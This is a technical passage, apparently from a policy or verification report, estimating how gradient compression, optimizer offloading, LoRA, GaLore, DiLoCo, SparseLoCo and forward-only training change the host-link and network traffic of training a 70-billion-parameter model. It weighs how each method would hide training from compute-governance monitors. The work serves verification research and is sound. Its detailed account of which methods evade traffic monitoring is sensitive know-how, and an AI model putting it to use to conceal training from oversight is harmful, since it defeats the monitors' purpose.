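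Early compression methods suited simpler optimizers than Adam. *1-bit Adam* made compression work with Adam by running the ordinary version first and then reusing its average of the squared gradients. By 2024 the savings had grown considerably. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) transformed each GPU's running average of gradients and sent only the largest components. Its models of 300 million and 1 billion parameters reached a loss comparable to AdamW's while sending up to 85 times less data per GPU.

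Researchers have mostly compressed gradients less aggressively for larger models. *Entropy-driven Dynamic Gradient Compression for Efficient LLM Training* (Yi, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the rank of the compressed gradients during training. On models of up to 12.1 billion parameters, this cut communication delays by up to 46% and training time by 16% without reducing quality. *Pier* (2025) similarly put the practical time saving at 10 to 20% when quality must be maintained.

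*SCAPE* reports larger savings on smaller models. Zheng and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter Llama model on 32 GPUs for 100,000 steps of 4.2 million tokens each.

| Run | Training loss | Validation loss | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, uncompressed | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.47 |
| AdamS, uncompressed | 2.11 | 2.32 | 2.47 |
| *SCAPE*, 10% of entries | 2.13 | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| *SCAPE*, 1% of entries | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.40 |

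Sending 1% of the entries barely changed the loss on new text (validation loss), but training loss was slightly higher. The run went through a dataset of about 6 billion tokens roughly 70 times, so a lower training loss could partly reflect memorization. The difference may matter more when a model sees most of its text only once or twice, because a higher training loss is then more likely to mean a worse model. The 345-million-parameter model's average score on the SuperGLUE language tests also fell, from 56.4 with uncompressed AdamW to 53.7 with 1% of the entries. The reference model is 140 times the size of the larger model in these quality tests.

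Compression can also increase the computation that training needs. Gruntkowska and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model until it reached a fixed loss. Their best method sent a tenth of the usual data per step but reduced the total data sent only sevenfold, which implies about 40% more steps. If the same held for an operator of governed chips, the chips would have to do about 40% more work.

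Many runs also begin with little or no compression. *1-bit Adam* starts with ordinary Adam, and *SCAPE* gradually lowers the share of entries sent from 100%. A verifier who recorded the start of such a run could work out the parameter count from the full payload.

### Why returning weights stay full size

In most of these experiments, the GPUs exchange gradients and then update the model themselves. If the optimizer step runs on another processor, that processor has to send the results back to the GPUs. Gruntkowska and colleagues give a method for compressing traffic in both directions, but in their experiments they follow the common practice of assuming that "broadcasting is free" and measure only what the workers send.

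Compressed gradients do not automatically lead to compressed updates. Suppose the optimizer's running average of the gradients for a small layer is a matrix of rank 1, and Adam divides each entry by the square root of its average squared gradient:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Adam's divisor | 2, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 6 | 3, 6, 18 |
| Update, before the learning rate | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.5 |

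In the average gradient, the second and third rows are multiples of the first, so two lists of three numbers describe the whole matrix. In the update, no row is a combination of the other two, so the matrix has full rank and two such lists cannot describe it. The governed chip could calculate the update from the compressed gradient, but only if it stored Adam's averages, and then there would be no need to offload the optimizer step.

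The result depends on the optimizer. Muon rescales a matrix as a whole, so it would divide the average gradient above by 14, leaving its rank at 1. *Dion* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of update with low-rank approximations and tests the method on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

100-fold compression would reduce the reference model's traffic to the following amounts, not counting any data on positions. The last column gives the combined traffic of all 1,024 chips, averaged over a 4.1-second step.

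| Compression | Out per step | In per step | Total | Average rate, out and in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 GB | 140 GB | 280 GB | 34 GB/s and 34 GB/s |
| Gradients only | 1.4 GB | 140 GB | 141.4 GB | 0.34 GB/s and 34 GB/s |
| Both directions | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB | 2.8 GB | 0.34 GB/s and 0.34 GB/s |

However strongly the operator compresses the gradients, the total cannot fall below half of the original unless the returning data shrinks too.

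If the optimizer runs at another site, the incoming traffic is again the stronger sign. The outgoing compressed gradients, at 340 MB/s, would roughly match the volume of text that Cankaya estimates 1,024 GPUs would send to customers. Full-size returning weights would stand out as much as before, and even weights compressed 100-fold would be about 50 times the volume of incoming prompts. But at 340 MB/s, the compressed weights would occupy less than 3% of one 100 Gbit/s line, so they might not stand out in the total traffic of a large site that regularly downloads datasets.

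Each chip would send and receive only 1.4 MB per step over a host link. An exact counter would record those bytes, but the packet headers on 20 MB of ordinary transfers add about as many.

### Ways to shrink the return

One option is to send the changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves. *SDP4Bit* (2024) found that quantizing weights directly to 4 bits raised the training loss, because weights vary widely in size. The differences between old and new weights lie in a narrower range, so 4 bits can represent them more accurately. With 4 bits per difference, the returning data in the reference case would total 35 GB.

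*SCAPE* shrinks the return payload by changing the update. In each step, it sets the running average to zero for every entry it does not send, so those weights change only through weight decay, a small proportional reduction that every GPU can calculate for itself. Only the selected 1% of new weights have to be sent back, and both sides already have their positions. The return payload can therefore be as small as the outgoing one, but only because most parameters receive no gradient-based update in that step.

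Reinforcement learning needs no such change to the optimizer, because rounding to 16 bits already hides most changes to the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights are unchanged after each step. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its BF16 value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at 0.000003, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, that change would take about 26 steps in the same direction. At the *SCAPE* run's peak learning rate of 0.0003, a single step would be enough, so the saving would be much smaller in that kind of training.

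The savings from sending only the changed weights also depend on the number format. In one run that *SparseRL-Sync* measured, a step changed 0.6% of the BF16 weights but over 99% of the 32-bit ones. A system that returns 32-bit weights, as *SuperOffload* does, would therefore save almost nothing.

The gradients in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments were about 99% non-zero. If an operator offloaded the optimizer step in reinforcement learning and compressed only the returning weights, traffic in the reference case would again total about 141 GB, but nearly all of it would be outgoing. A verifier who looks for equal traffic in both directions would miss both this case and the one with compressed gradients.

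### Systems built for the host link

Lan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ZenFlow*, reduce traffic between GPU and CPU by dividing the optimizer's work between them. They found that when they fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters, the largest 1% of gradient entries accounted for about 90% of the gradient's squared size. *ZenFlow* works as follows:

1. The GPU updates the most important parameters itself in every step.
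2. It sends all the other gradients to the CPU, which adds them up.
3. Every four steps, the CPU updates the remaining parameters and returns their new weights.

*ZenFlow* therefore delays most updates, although it eventually uses every gradient.

*ZenFlow*'s average traffic per step is (S + 1)(1 − k)M/S, where M is the size of a full set of gradients, k is the share of parameters that the GPU updates and S is the number of steps between CPU updates. ZeRO-Offload's is 2M. Lan and colleagues report "2× lower PCIe traffic", but they derive the saving from this formula and do not report a byte count. In their example, k is 10% and S is 4, so traffic falls to 1.125M, a factor of 1.8. With the default k of 1%, the factor is 1.6. The formula also omits the traffic from moving optimizer state for the GPU-updated parameters to CPU memory and back, which *ZenFlow* does to save space on the GPU.

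Training the reference model with the default settings would send out 139 GB of gradients in every step and return 139 GB of weights every fourth step, or 35 GB per step on average. Almost all the saving is in the returning weights, so a verifier would still see nearly a full set of gradients leaving in each step.

The 90% figure also overstates how much of the gradient the GPU handles. To reduce the work of selection, *ZenFlow* chooses whole columns of each weight matrix rather than single entries. Across four models and two optimizers, the top 1% of columns held 46% to 69% of the gradient's squared size. Lan and colleagues calculate that delaying the rest could slow convergence by a factor of 1.18, assuming the delayed gradients hold only 10% of the squared size. For Qwen2.5-7B, where they hold 32%, the same formula gives 1.5. In tests, the delay did little harm with updates every four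 steps. On four language tasks, a 14.3-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored at most 0.03 percentage points below the same model trained with ZeRO-Offload. In another test, waiting 16 steps between updates lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

*Practical Offloading for Fine-Tuning LLM on Commodity GPU via Learned Sparse Projectors* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LSP-Offload, which compresses traffic in both directions by running Adam on the compressed gradient. The GPU multiplies each gradient matrix by two matrices that are mostly zeros, which produces a smaller square matrix with d rows and columns. The CPU updates Adam's running averages at that size and returns an update of the same size, which the GPU expands with the same two matrices. The returned update never has more than d² entries, even if Adam's scaling gives it full rank.

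Chen and colleagues recommend setting d to half the width of the original matrix, which shrinks a square matrix to a quarter of its size. The reference case would then need about 35 GB in each direction. A 6.7-billion-parameter coding model trained with LSP-Offload scored 66.4 on programming tests after 15 hours. With ZeRO-Offload, it scored 64.8 in the same time and 66.7 after 30 hours. Each update is limited to the patterns that the two matrices can express, so LSP-Offload replaces the matrices when they no longer fit the gradients well.

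LSP-Offload's traffic would be equal in both directions, fixed in size and regular, like the traffic of a moved optimizer step. But its size would not match the parameter count, and the verifier may not know which d the operator chose.

The next table applies these methods to an offloaded optimizer step for the reference model. The row for *SCAPE* is an extrapolation, because Zheng and colleagues used it between GPUs.

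| Method | Out per step | In per step | Largest model with a quality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZenFlow*, default settings | 139 GB | 35 GB on average | 14.3 billion parameters |
| LSP-Offload, half-width | 35 GB | 35 GB | 6.7 billion |
| *SCAPE*, 1% of entries | at least 2.1 GB | 1.4 GB | 0.5 billion |

The methods that compress gradients most have the weakest evidence at large scale. *ZenFlow* and LSP-Offload were also tested only in fine-tuning, which changes a model much less than training it from scratch.

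### Why theory sets no practical minimum

If offloaded training provably had to send a minimum number of bytes, a verifier could rule it out whenever a link carried less. Mathematicians have proved such minimums, but for problems that differ from language model training in important ways.

In *Limits on Gradient Compression for Stochastic Optimization*, Mayekar and Tyagi (2020) asked how many bits each gradient needs for training to converge as fast as it would without compression. The answer depends on how they limit the gradient's size. If they limit its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squares), the minimum is proportional to the number of parameters, d. The theorem doesn't fix the number of bits per parameter, but one bit per parameter would be 8.75 GB for the reference model.

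If the limit is instead on the sum of the gradient entries' absolute values, the minimum message size grows only in proportion to the logarithm of d. The sender picks one entry at random, with larger entries more likely, and sends its position and sign. For 70 billion parameters, this takes about 37 bits. But even without compression, the number of steps needed to guarantee convergence in this setting can grow in proportion to d, so the whole run can still generate a lot of traffic although each message is tiny.

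Both results concern the hardest functions in a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions, and a language model's loss is not convex. They also assume that the sender compresses each gradient without using information from earlier steps, which excludes error feedback.

Alistarh and Korhonen (2020), in *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, allow any method and any amount of local computation. They consider N machines, each with its own function of d variables, that together look for the point where the sum of the functions is smallest. The total communication must be at least proportional to

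N × d × log(βd / (Nε))

where ε is the permitted error and β measures how sharply the sum curves. This minimum covers the whole run, so a method can send less in each step if it takes more steps.

Even if this minimum applied to language models, it would permit extreme compression. As an illustration, if the unknown constant and β/(Nε) were both 1, each machine's share would be about 36 bits per parameter, or 315 GB for the reference model. An uncompressed run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 6 million steps and send 280 GB per step, so the minimum for the whole run is only slightly more than the traffic of one step.

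Work on such limits continues. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) relates the problem to estimating an average from compressed samples.

Alistarh and Korhonen's proof also depends on each machine having information that the others lack. When one operator offloads its own training, both processors can have the same weights and text, so an accelerator at the receiving end could calculate the gradients itself, as in the earlier case of repeating the whole step elsewhere.

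## Low-rank, partial and infrequent updates

Besides compressing gradients, an operator can reduce traffic by changing the training run itself. Some methods train fewer parameters, some run the optimizer on a smaller problem, and some let copies of the model train separately for many steps before exchanging results. These methods have cut traffic by factors of up to a few thousand, so they challenge the fifth premise even more than compression does. But most of the largest savings require each copy to run its own optimizer steps, so an operator who moves the optimizer off the governed chips loses those savings. The main exception is LoRA, a fine-tuning method whose optimizer traffic is small wherever the optimizer runs.

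### LoRA: training small added matrices

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. Where the original model multiplies by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, the adapted model multiplies by

W + BA

Here B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and the rank r is small. Only A and B have gradients and optimizer state, so the number of trained values falls from mn to r(m + n). For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix at rank 16, the number falls from 67 million to 262,144, a factor of 256.

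Traffic in both directions shrinks by that factor, because the optimizer receives gradients and returns new values only for A and B. If LoRA adapted the whole reference model at this ratio, it would train 273 million values. Moving the optimizer step would send 0.55 GB each way, or about 1.1 GB per step instead of 280 GB. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, the factor is about 410.

LoRA's two thin matrices resemble those in PowerSGD, but PowerSGD fits new ones to every gradient, so over many steps the weights can change in any direction. LoRA limits the total change to each weight matrix over the run to rank r. The 1.1 GB is the complete gradient for the parameters being trained, so an operator could compress it further.

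"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" (2021) applied LoRA to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the method can be used on very large models. It is mainly a fine-tuning method, because a model that starts from random weights needs much larger changes than a low-rank matrix can express. Gargiulo and Kulp write that LoRA is less flexible than full fine-tuning but generally runs much faster. A simpler way to train part of a model is to freeze whole layers. Training only 8 of the reference model's 80 layers would send about 28 GB per step.

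Small adapters remove the ordinary reason for offloading, which is to free memory on the chips. At 12 bytes per trained value, their optimizer state and 32-bit weights take up 3.3 GB, compared with 840 GB for the full model. Spread over 1,024 chips, the 3.3 GB comes to about 3 MB per chip. Moving it to CPU memory would free almost no chip memory, so a verifier who detected such a transfer would have reason to ask about it. The transfer would be hard to detect, though, because each chip would send and receive only about half a megabyte per step.

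The governed chips would still do most of the computation. Ordinary training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass, two to carry the error back through the layers, and two to compute the weight gradients. LoRA training takes about four because frozen weights need no gradients. The chips' activity would therefore still include a backward pass, although disguised LoRA was the hardest case in both sets of detection experiments described earlier.

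### When LoRA traffic looks like serving

On a small system, the frozen weights may not fit on the GPU, so software must stream them from CPU memory. This undermines the earlier test, which uses outgoing traffic to tell training from serving, because LoRA training can send out less than serving does. A server generating answers for 1,000 users sends out about 328 MB for every 140 GB of weights that arrive. LoRA training loads the weights two or three times per step and sends out at most 0.55 GB per step, which is at most 180 to 270 MB for every 140 GB that arrives.

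Checking the contents of the traffic would also help less, because only the small adapters change. The frozen weights are the same every time, as they are in serving.

Power use could still distinguish LoRA training from inference. At the reference chips' speed, a server that processes 1,000 tokens each time it loads the weights spends about 0.35 seconds computing and 2.6 seconds loading, so its GPU is mostly idle. An operator training with LoRA would normally process enough text per load to keep the GPU busy. A server that reads long prompts in bulk would also keep its GPU busy, so the verifier would have to look for signs of the backward pass.

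Poor detection of LoRA may be acceptable under a limit on large pretraining runs, but not under a rule against fine-tuning certain models.

### GaLore: a smaller problem for the optimizer

GaLore keeps all the weights trainable but runs the optimizer on a projection of the gradient, which is a smaller matrix that captures its main patterns:

1. The GPU computes the full gradient G, with m rows and n columns.
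2. It multiplies G by a thin matrix P, turned on its side, to get a matrix R with r rows and n columns.
3. Adam runs on R, keeps its averages at that size and returns an update N of the same size.
4. The GPU multiplies P by N to get the update for the full matrix.

The software computes a new P from the current gradient every few hundred steps.

If the operator moved step 3 to a CPU, R would go to the CPU and N would come back. The return traffic would shrink as much as the outgoing traffic because, although Adam can raise the rank of an update, as the earlier example showed, here it never works on the full-size matrix. With r at a quarter of the matrix's width, the reference case would send 35 GB each way. LSP-Offload works similarly and produces the same volume at its recommended setting.

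Each update is limited to r patterns, but the patterns change with P, so the total change to the weights can have full rank. GaLore can therefore be used for pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Its developers have pretrained models of 7 billion parameters at a quarter of full rank, with results close to those of ordinary training.

Updating GaLore's projection matrix P every few hundred steps could reveal more than the regular traffic. If the CPU computes P, it needs a full gradient, so 140 GB would leave the governed chips at each update, and the size of that transfer would let the verifier infer the parameter count. The transfer isn't needed if the GPU computes P. GaLore also reduces the need for offloading, because at a quarter of full rank Adam's two averages take up 140 GB instead of 560 GB.

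### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients in every step. Over the internet, this is hopelessly slow for large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the time to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way at 5,000 years. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) avoids most of the exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes the basic method:

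1. Several groups of chips, called learners, start with identical copies of the model and train on different data.
2. Each learner takes H complete training steps on its own, usually with AdamW.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from its starting weights. The difference serves as a gradient for the whole period.
4. The system averages these differences, and a second, simpler optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights.

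If each learner were a copy of the reference cluster and H were 30, it would send and receive 140 GB about every two minutes. That averages 1.1 GB/s each way, compared with 34 GB/s if it exchanged data at every step.

The saving disappears if another processor performs the optimizer step. A learner can take 30 steps alone because it has everything it needs to update its weights after each one. Governed chips that only compute gradients must wait for new weights before each step. They could add up the gradients from 30 batches and send the total once, but that is the same as taking one step with a batch 30 times as large. In the reference case, that batch would be 120 million tokens, nearly twice the largest in the Olmo-core runs, and training would probably be less efficient per token.

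The second optimizer is easier to move. *Decoupled DiLoCo* runs it on CPU-only machines, which perform a few operations per parameter while the learners' accelerators run complete training steps. A verifier with accurate records from the accelerators would still see all the signs of training.

DiLoCo causes a different problem for verification, because governed chips might be only one of several learners. Their records would show complete training steps but understate the size of the run. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that even groups of about 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

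### From bursts to a steady flow

DiLoCo reduces the average rate but still sends a full set of weight differences at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which also lowers the peak. *Decoupled DiLoCo* uses 24 fragments and exchanges one in each step. For the reference model, that would be 5.8 GB each way per step. Each exchange can take up to two steps while training continues, so training need not pause and traffic need not spike. A cumulative counter would still record 140 GB each way over 24 steps.

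*AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the interval between exchanges during training, so they may not come at a fixed period. It reports 27% less communication than DiLoCo in pretraining and 24.6% less in fine-tuning.

Heavy transfers on the host link can coincide with low network traffic. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, each learner copies its updated model to CPU memory after every step so that the CPUs can send out fragments without delaying the accelerators. In the reference case, 140 GB would leave each learner's accelerators in every step, and 5.8 GB of updated weights would return. An optimizer step moved to the CPUs during reinforcement learning could produce almost the same pattern, with 140 GB of gradients leaving and a few gigabytes of changed weights returning, so the two would be hard to distinguish by byte counts.

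*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight learners, and their results match those of data-parallel training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data-parallel training, and scored 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 58.7. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a few percent of the capacity of one 100 Gbit/s line.

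Researchers disagree about whether these methods reduce model quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that combining the copies less often makes the combined model worse, but it also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match or beat data-parallel training with the same compute.

Operators might adopt DiLoCo for its fault tolerance, even if their networks are fast. In Google's system, groups of chips don't wait for one another, so a failed chip stops only its own group. With simulated failures at the scale of 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training. If honest operators adopt such systems inside their own data centers, light traffic between groups of chips will become normal in declared training.

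### A 72-billion-parameter run over the internet

SparseLoCo combines infrequent exchanges with compression. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) found that sending only the largest entries of DiLoCo's weight differences gave poor results. SparseLoCo drops the momentum from DiLoCo's second optimizer and relies instead on error feedback, which has a similar effect. The paper compared several methods using eight copies of a 512-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

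| Method | Loss | Size of one update | Exchanges | Total per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, exchange in every step | 2.69 | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

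With 3.12% of entries, SparseLoCo sent nearly 900 times less data than ordinary training and had almost the same loss.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to pretrain a model with 72 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, almost exactly the same as the reference case. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, sending 64 of every 4,096 entries, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each participant therefore sent about 2 GB per exchange.

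The published compression ratio of 146 for this payload is relative to 32-bit values, so the ratio relative to 16-bit values is 73. Because participants exchanged data only every 30 steps, each sent about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step.

Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. With 20 participants, each had to download 19 updates, or about 37 GB. Lidin and colleagues give the download limit as 500 Mb/s, but downloading 37 GB at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The 70-second figure fits if they meant megabytes.

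A participant with eight GPUs sent 1.6 MB/s and received 29 MB/s, averaged over a round. Cankaya estimates that eight GPUs serving text would send about 3 MB/s and receive about 0.05 MB/s of prompts. The training participant would therefore send less than an ordinary server but receive more than 500 times as much. Its incoming traffic would also far exceed the 125 KB/s cap discussed earlier. At that rate, downloading one round's updates would take three and a half days.

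The participants exchanged updates through a cloud storage service, so flow records at one site would show traffic with that service, not the other sites. Each group of GPUs also shared one copy of the model, which requires frequent exchanges of weights and gradients within the group. Counters inside the server would record those exchanges.

Each exchange also generated traffic on the host links, as the software moved Adam's averages to CPU memory and brought in the stored errors for compression, then reversed the swap. If all of these were 32-bit values, about 860 GB crossed the links in each direction per round, more than 400 times the size of the update each participant sent over the internet.

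The model's quality is hard to separate from other differences. The table compares it with two models trained in single data centers.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training recipes. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and newer training data could hide a loss in performance from infrequent exchange. The run still shows that SparseLoCo works at the reference model's size. The run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

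The company 0G reports that its DiLoCoX framework scales to 107 billion parameters and communicates 357 times more efficiently than the standard exchange. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* notes that methods like SparseLoCo require every participant to hold the full model, and presents a different way to pretrain at the scale of 100 billion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, *FoMoE* (2026) removes this requirement by distributing the experts among the participants. *DistP* (2026) lists LoRDO, which combines local training with low-rank updates to save optimizer memory.

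### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the trainer can send the generators only the 16-bit weights that changed. Unlike LoRA, this does not limit what the model can learn, because the optimizer still updates all the 32-bit weights and the generators end up with exactly the same 16-bit weights as if they had received a full copy.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights were unchanged at each step. This share varied little across five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and never fell below 98% over 400 steps. It was also above 98% when they compared weights eight steps apart, so a generator that misses a few updates can still catch up with a small transfer. An operator can't easily change this, because learning rates high enough to alter many more weights made training unstable.

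In a live test over the public internet, updates for a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, a 130-fold reduction. The reduction may be smaller for larger models. Ruan and colleagues' figure of 1.85% for a 72-billion-parameter model implies roughly 3 GB per update for the reference model, including the positions. A generator joining the run would still need to receive a complete 140 GB copy at the start.

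When several trainers work on the same model, they also have to exchange results. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with a rule under which trainers send only changes large enough to alter a 16-bit weight and store the rest for later. With exchanges every eight steps, each trainer of the 7-billion-parameter model sent 1.77 GB per exchange, instead of 30.5 GB under plain DiLoCo. Averaged over all steps, that is about 138 times less than sending 32-bit gradients at every step. By the end of training, accuracy on mathematics problems matched that of plain DiLoCo.

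Reinforcement learning requires shorter intervals between exchanges than pretraining does. Between exchanges, the generators keep using old weights while the trainers update the model, so the generators' answers increasingly differ from those the updated model would give. The longest intervals at which training remained stable were four steps for one model and eight for the others.

### Training with forward passes only

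Forward-only methods estimate how to change the weights without a backward pass. The best-known method for language models, MeZO, works as follows:

1. The software uses a short number, called a seed, to generate a random direction z with one entry per weight.
2. It measures the model's error twice, once with the weights moved slightly along z and once with them moved the same distance the other way.
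3. The difference between the two errors, divided by the distance between the two points, gives a score s.
4. The software changes the weights by −η · s · z, where η is the learning rate.

Any machine with the same seed can generate the same z, so copies of the model can stay identical by exchanging only seeds and scores, about 8 bytes per direction. If the reference cluster held 128 copies and each tried one direction per step, the messages would total about 1 KB per step.

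Each score measures the slope in only one direction, while the backward pass gives the slope for all 70 billion parameters at once. Forward-only training therefore tends to need many more steps, and in the worst case the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. MeZO was tested by fine-tuning models of up to 66 billion parameters. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already works, so small changes in a few directions can be enough.

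This is the most serious case for traffic monitoring, because the messages are far too small to stand out on any link and the chip never runs a backward pass. But no training work has been offloaded, since the chip changes its own weights and there are no averages to store elsewhere. If another processor calculated the new weights and sent them back, the chip would have to receive 140 GB at every step.

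The weight changes might show up in a power trace. The chip has to rewrite all its weights several times per step, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, like the optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp's rule detects. All the training in their recordings included a backward pass, so it is unknown whether their classifier would recognize forward-only training.

### Where the optimizer step runs

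The table applies these methods to the reference model. Its second and third columns give the total traffic in both directions, per copy of the model per step. The second column assumes that another processor performs the optimizer step, and the third assumes that each copy performs its own.

| Method | Optimizer step moved | Optimizer step stays | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 1.1 GB | 1.1 GB | fine-tuning |
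| GaLore, quarter rank | 70 GB | 70 GB | pretraining and fine-tuning |
| DiLoCo, every 30 steps | 280 GB | 9.3 GB | pretraining |
| SparseLoCo, as in *Covenant-72B*, 20 copies | 280 GB before compression | 1.3 GB | pretraining |
| Sending only changed weights | about 143 GB | about 3 GB per generator | reinforcement learning |
| Forward-only training | 140 GB | about 1 KB | fine-tuning |

GaLore is the only method in the table that reduces traffic in both directions for an operator pretraining a large model with the optimizer step on ungoverned processors. At the rank its developers tested, it reduces traffic by only a factor of four. Larger reductions would require the aggressive gradient compression described earlier, which researchers have tested mainly on much smaller models.
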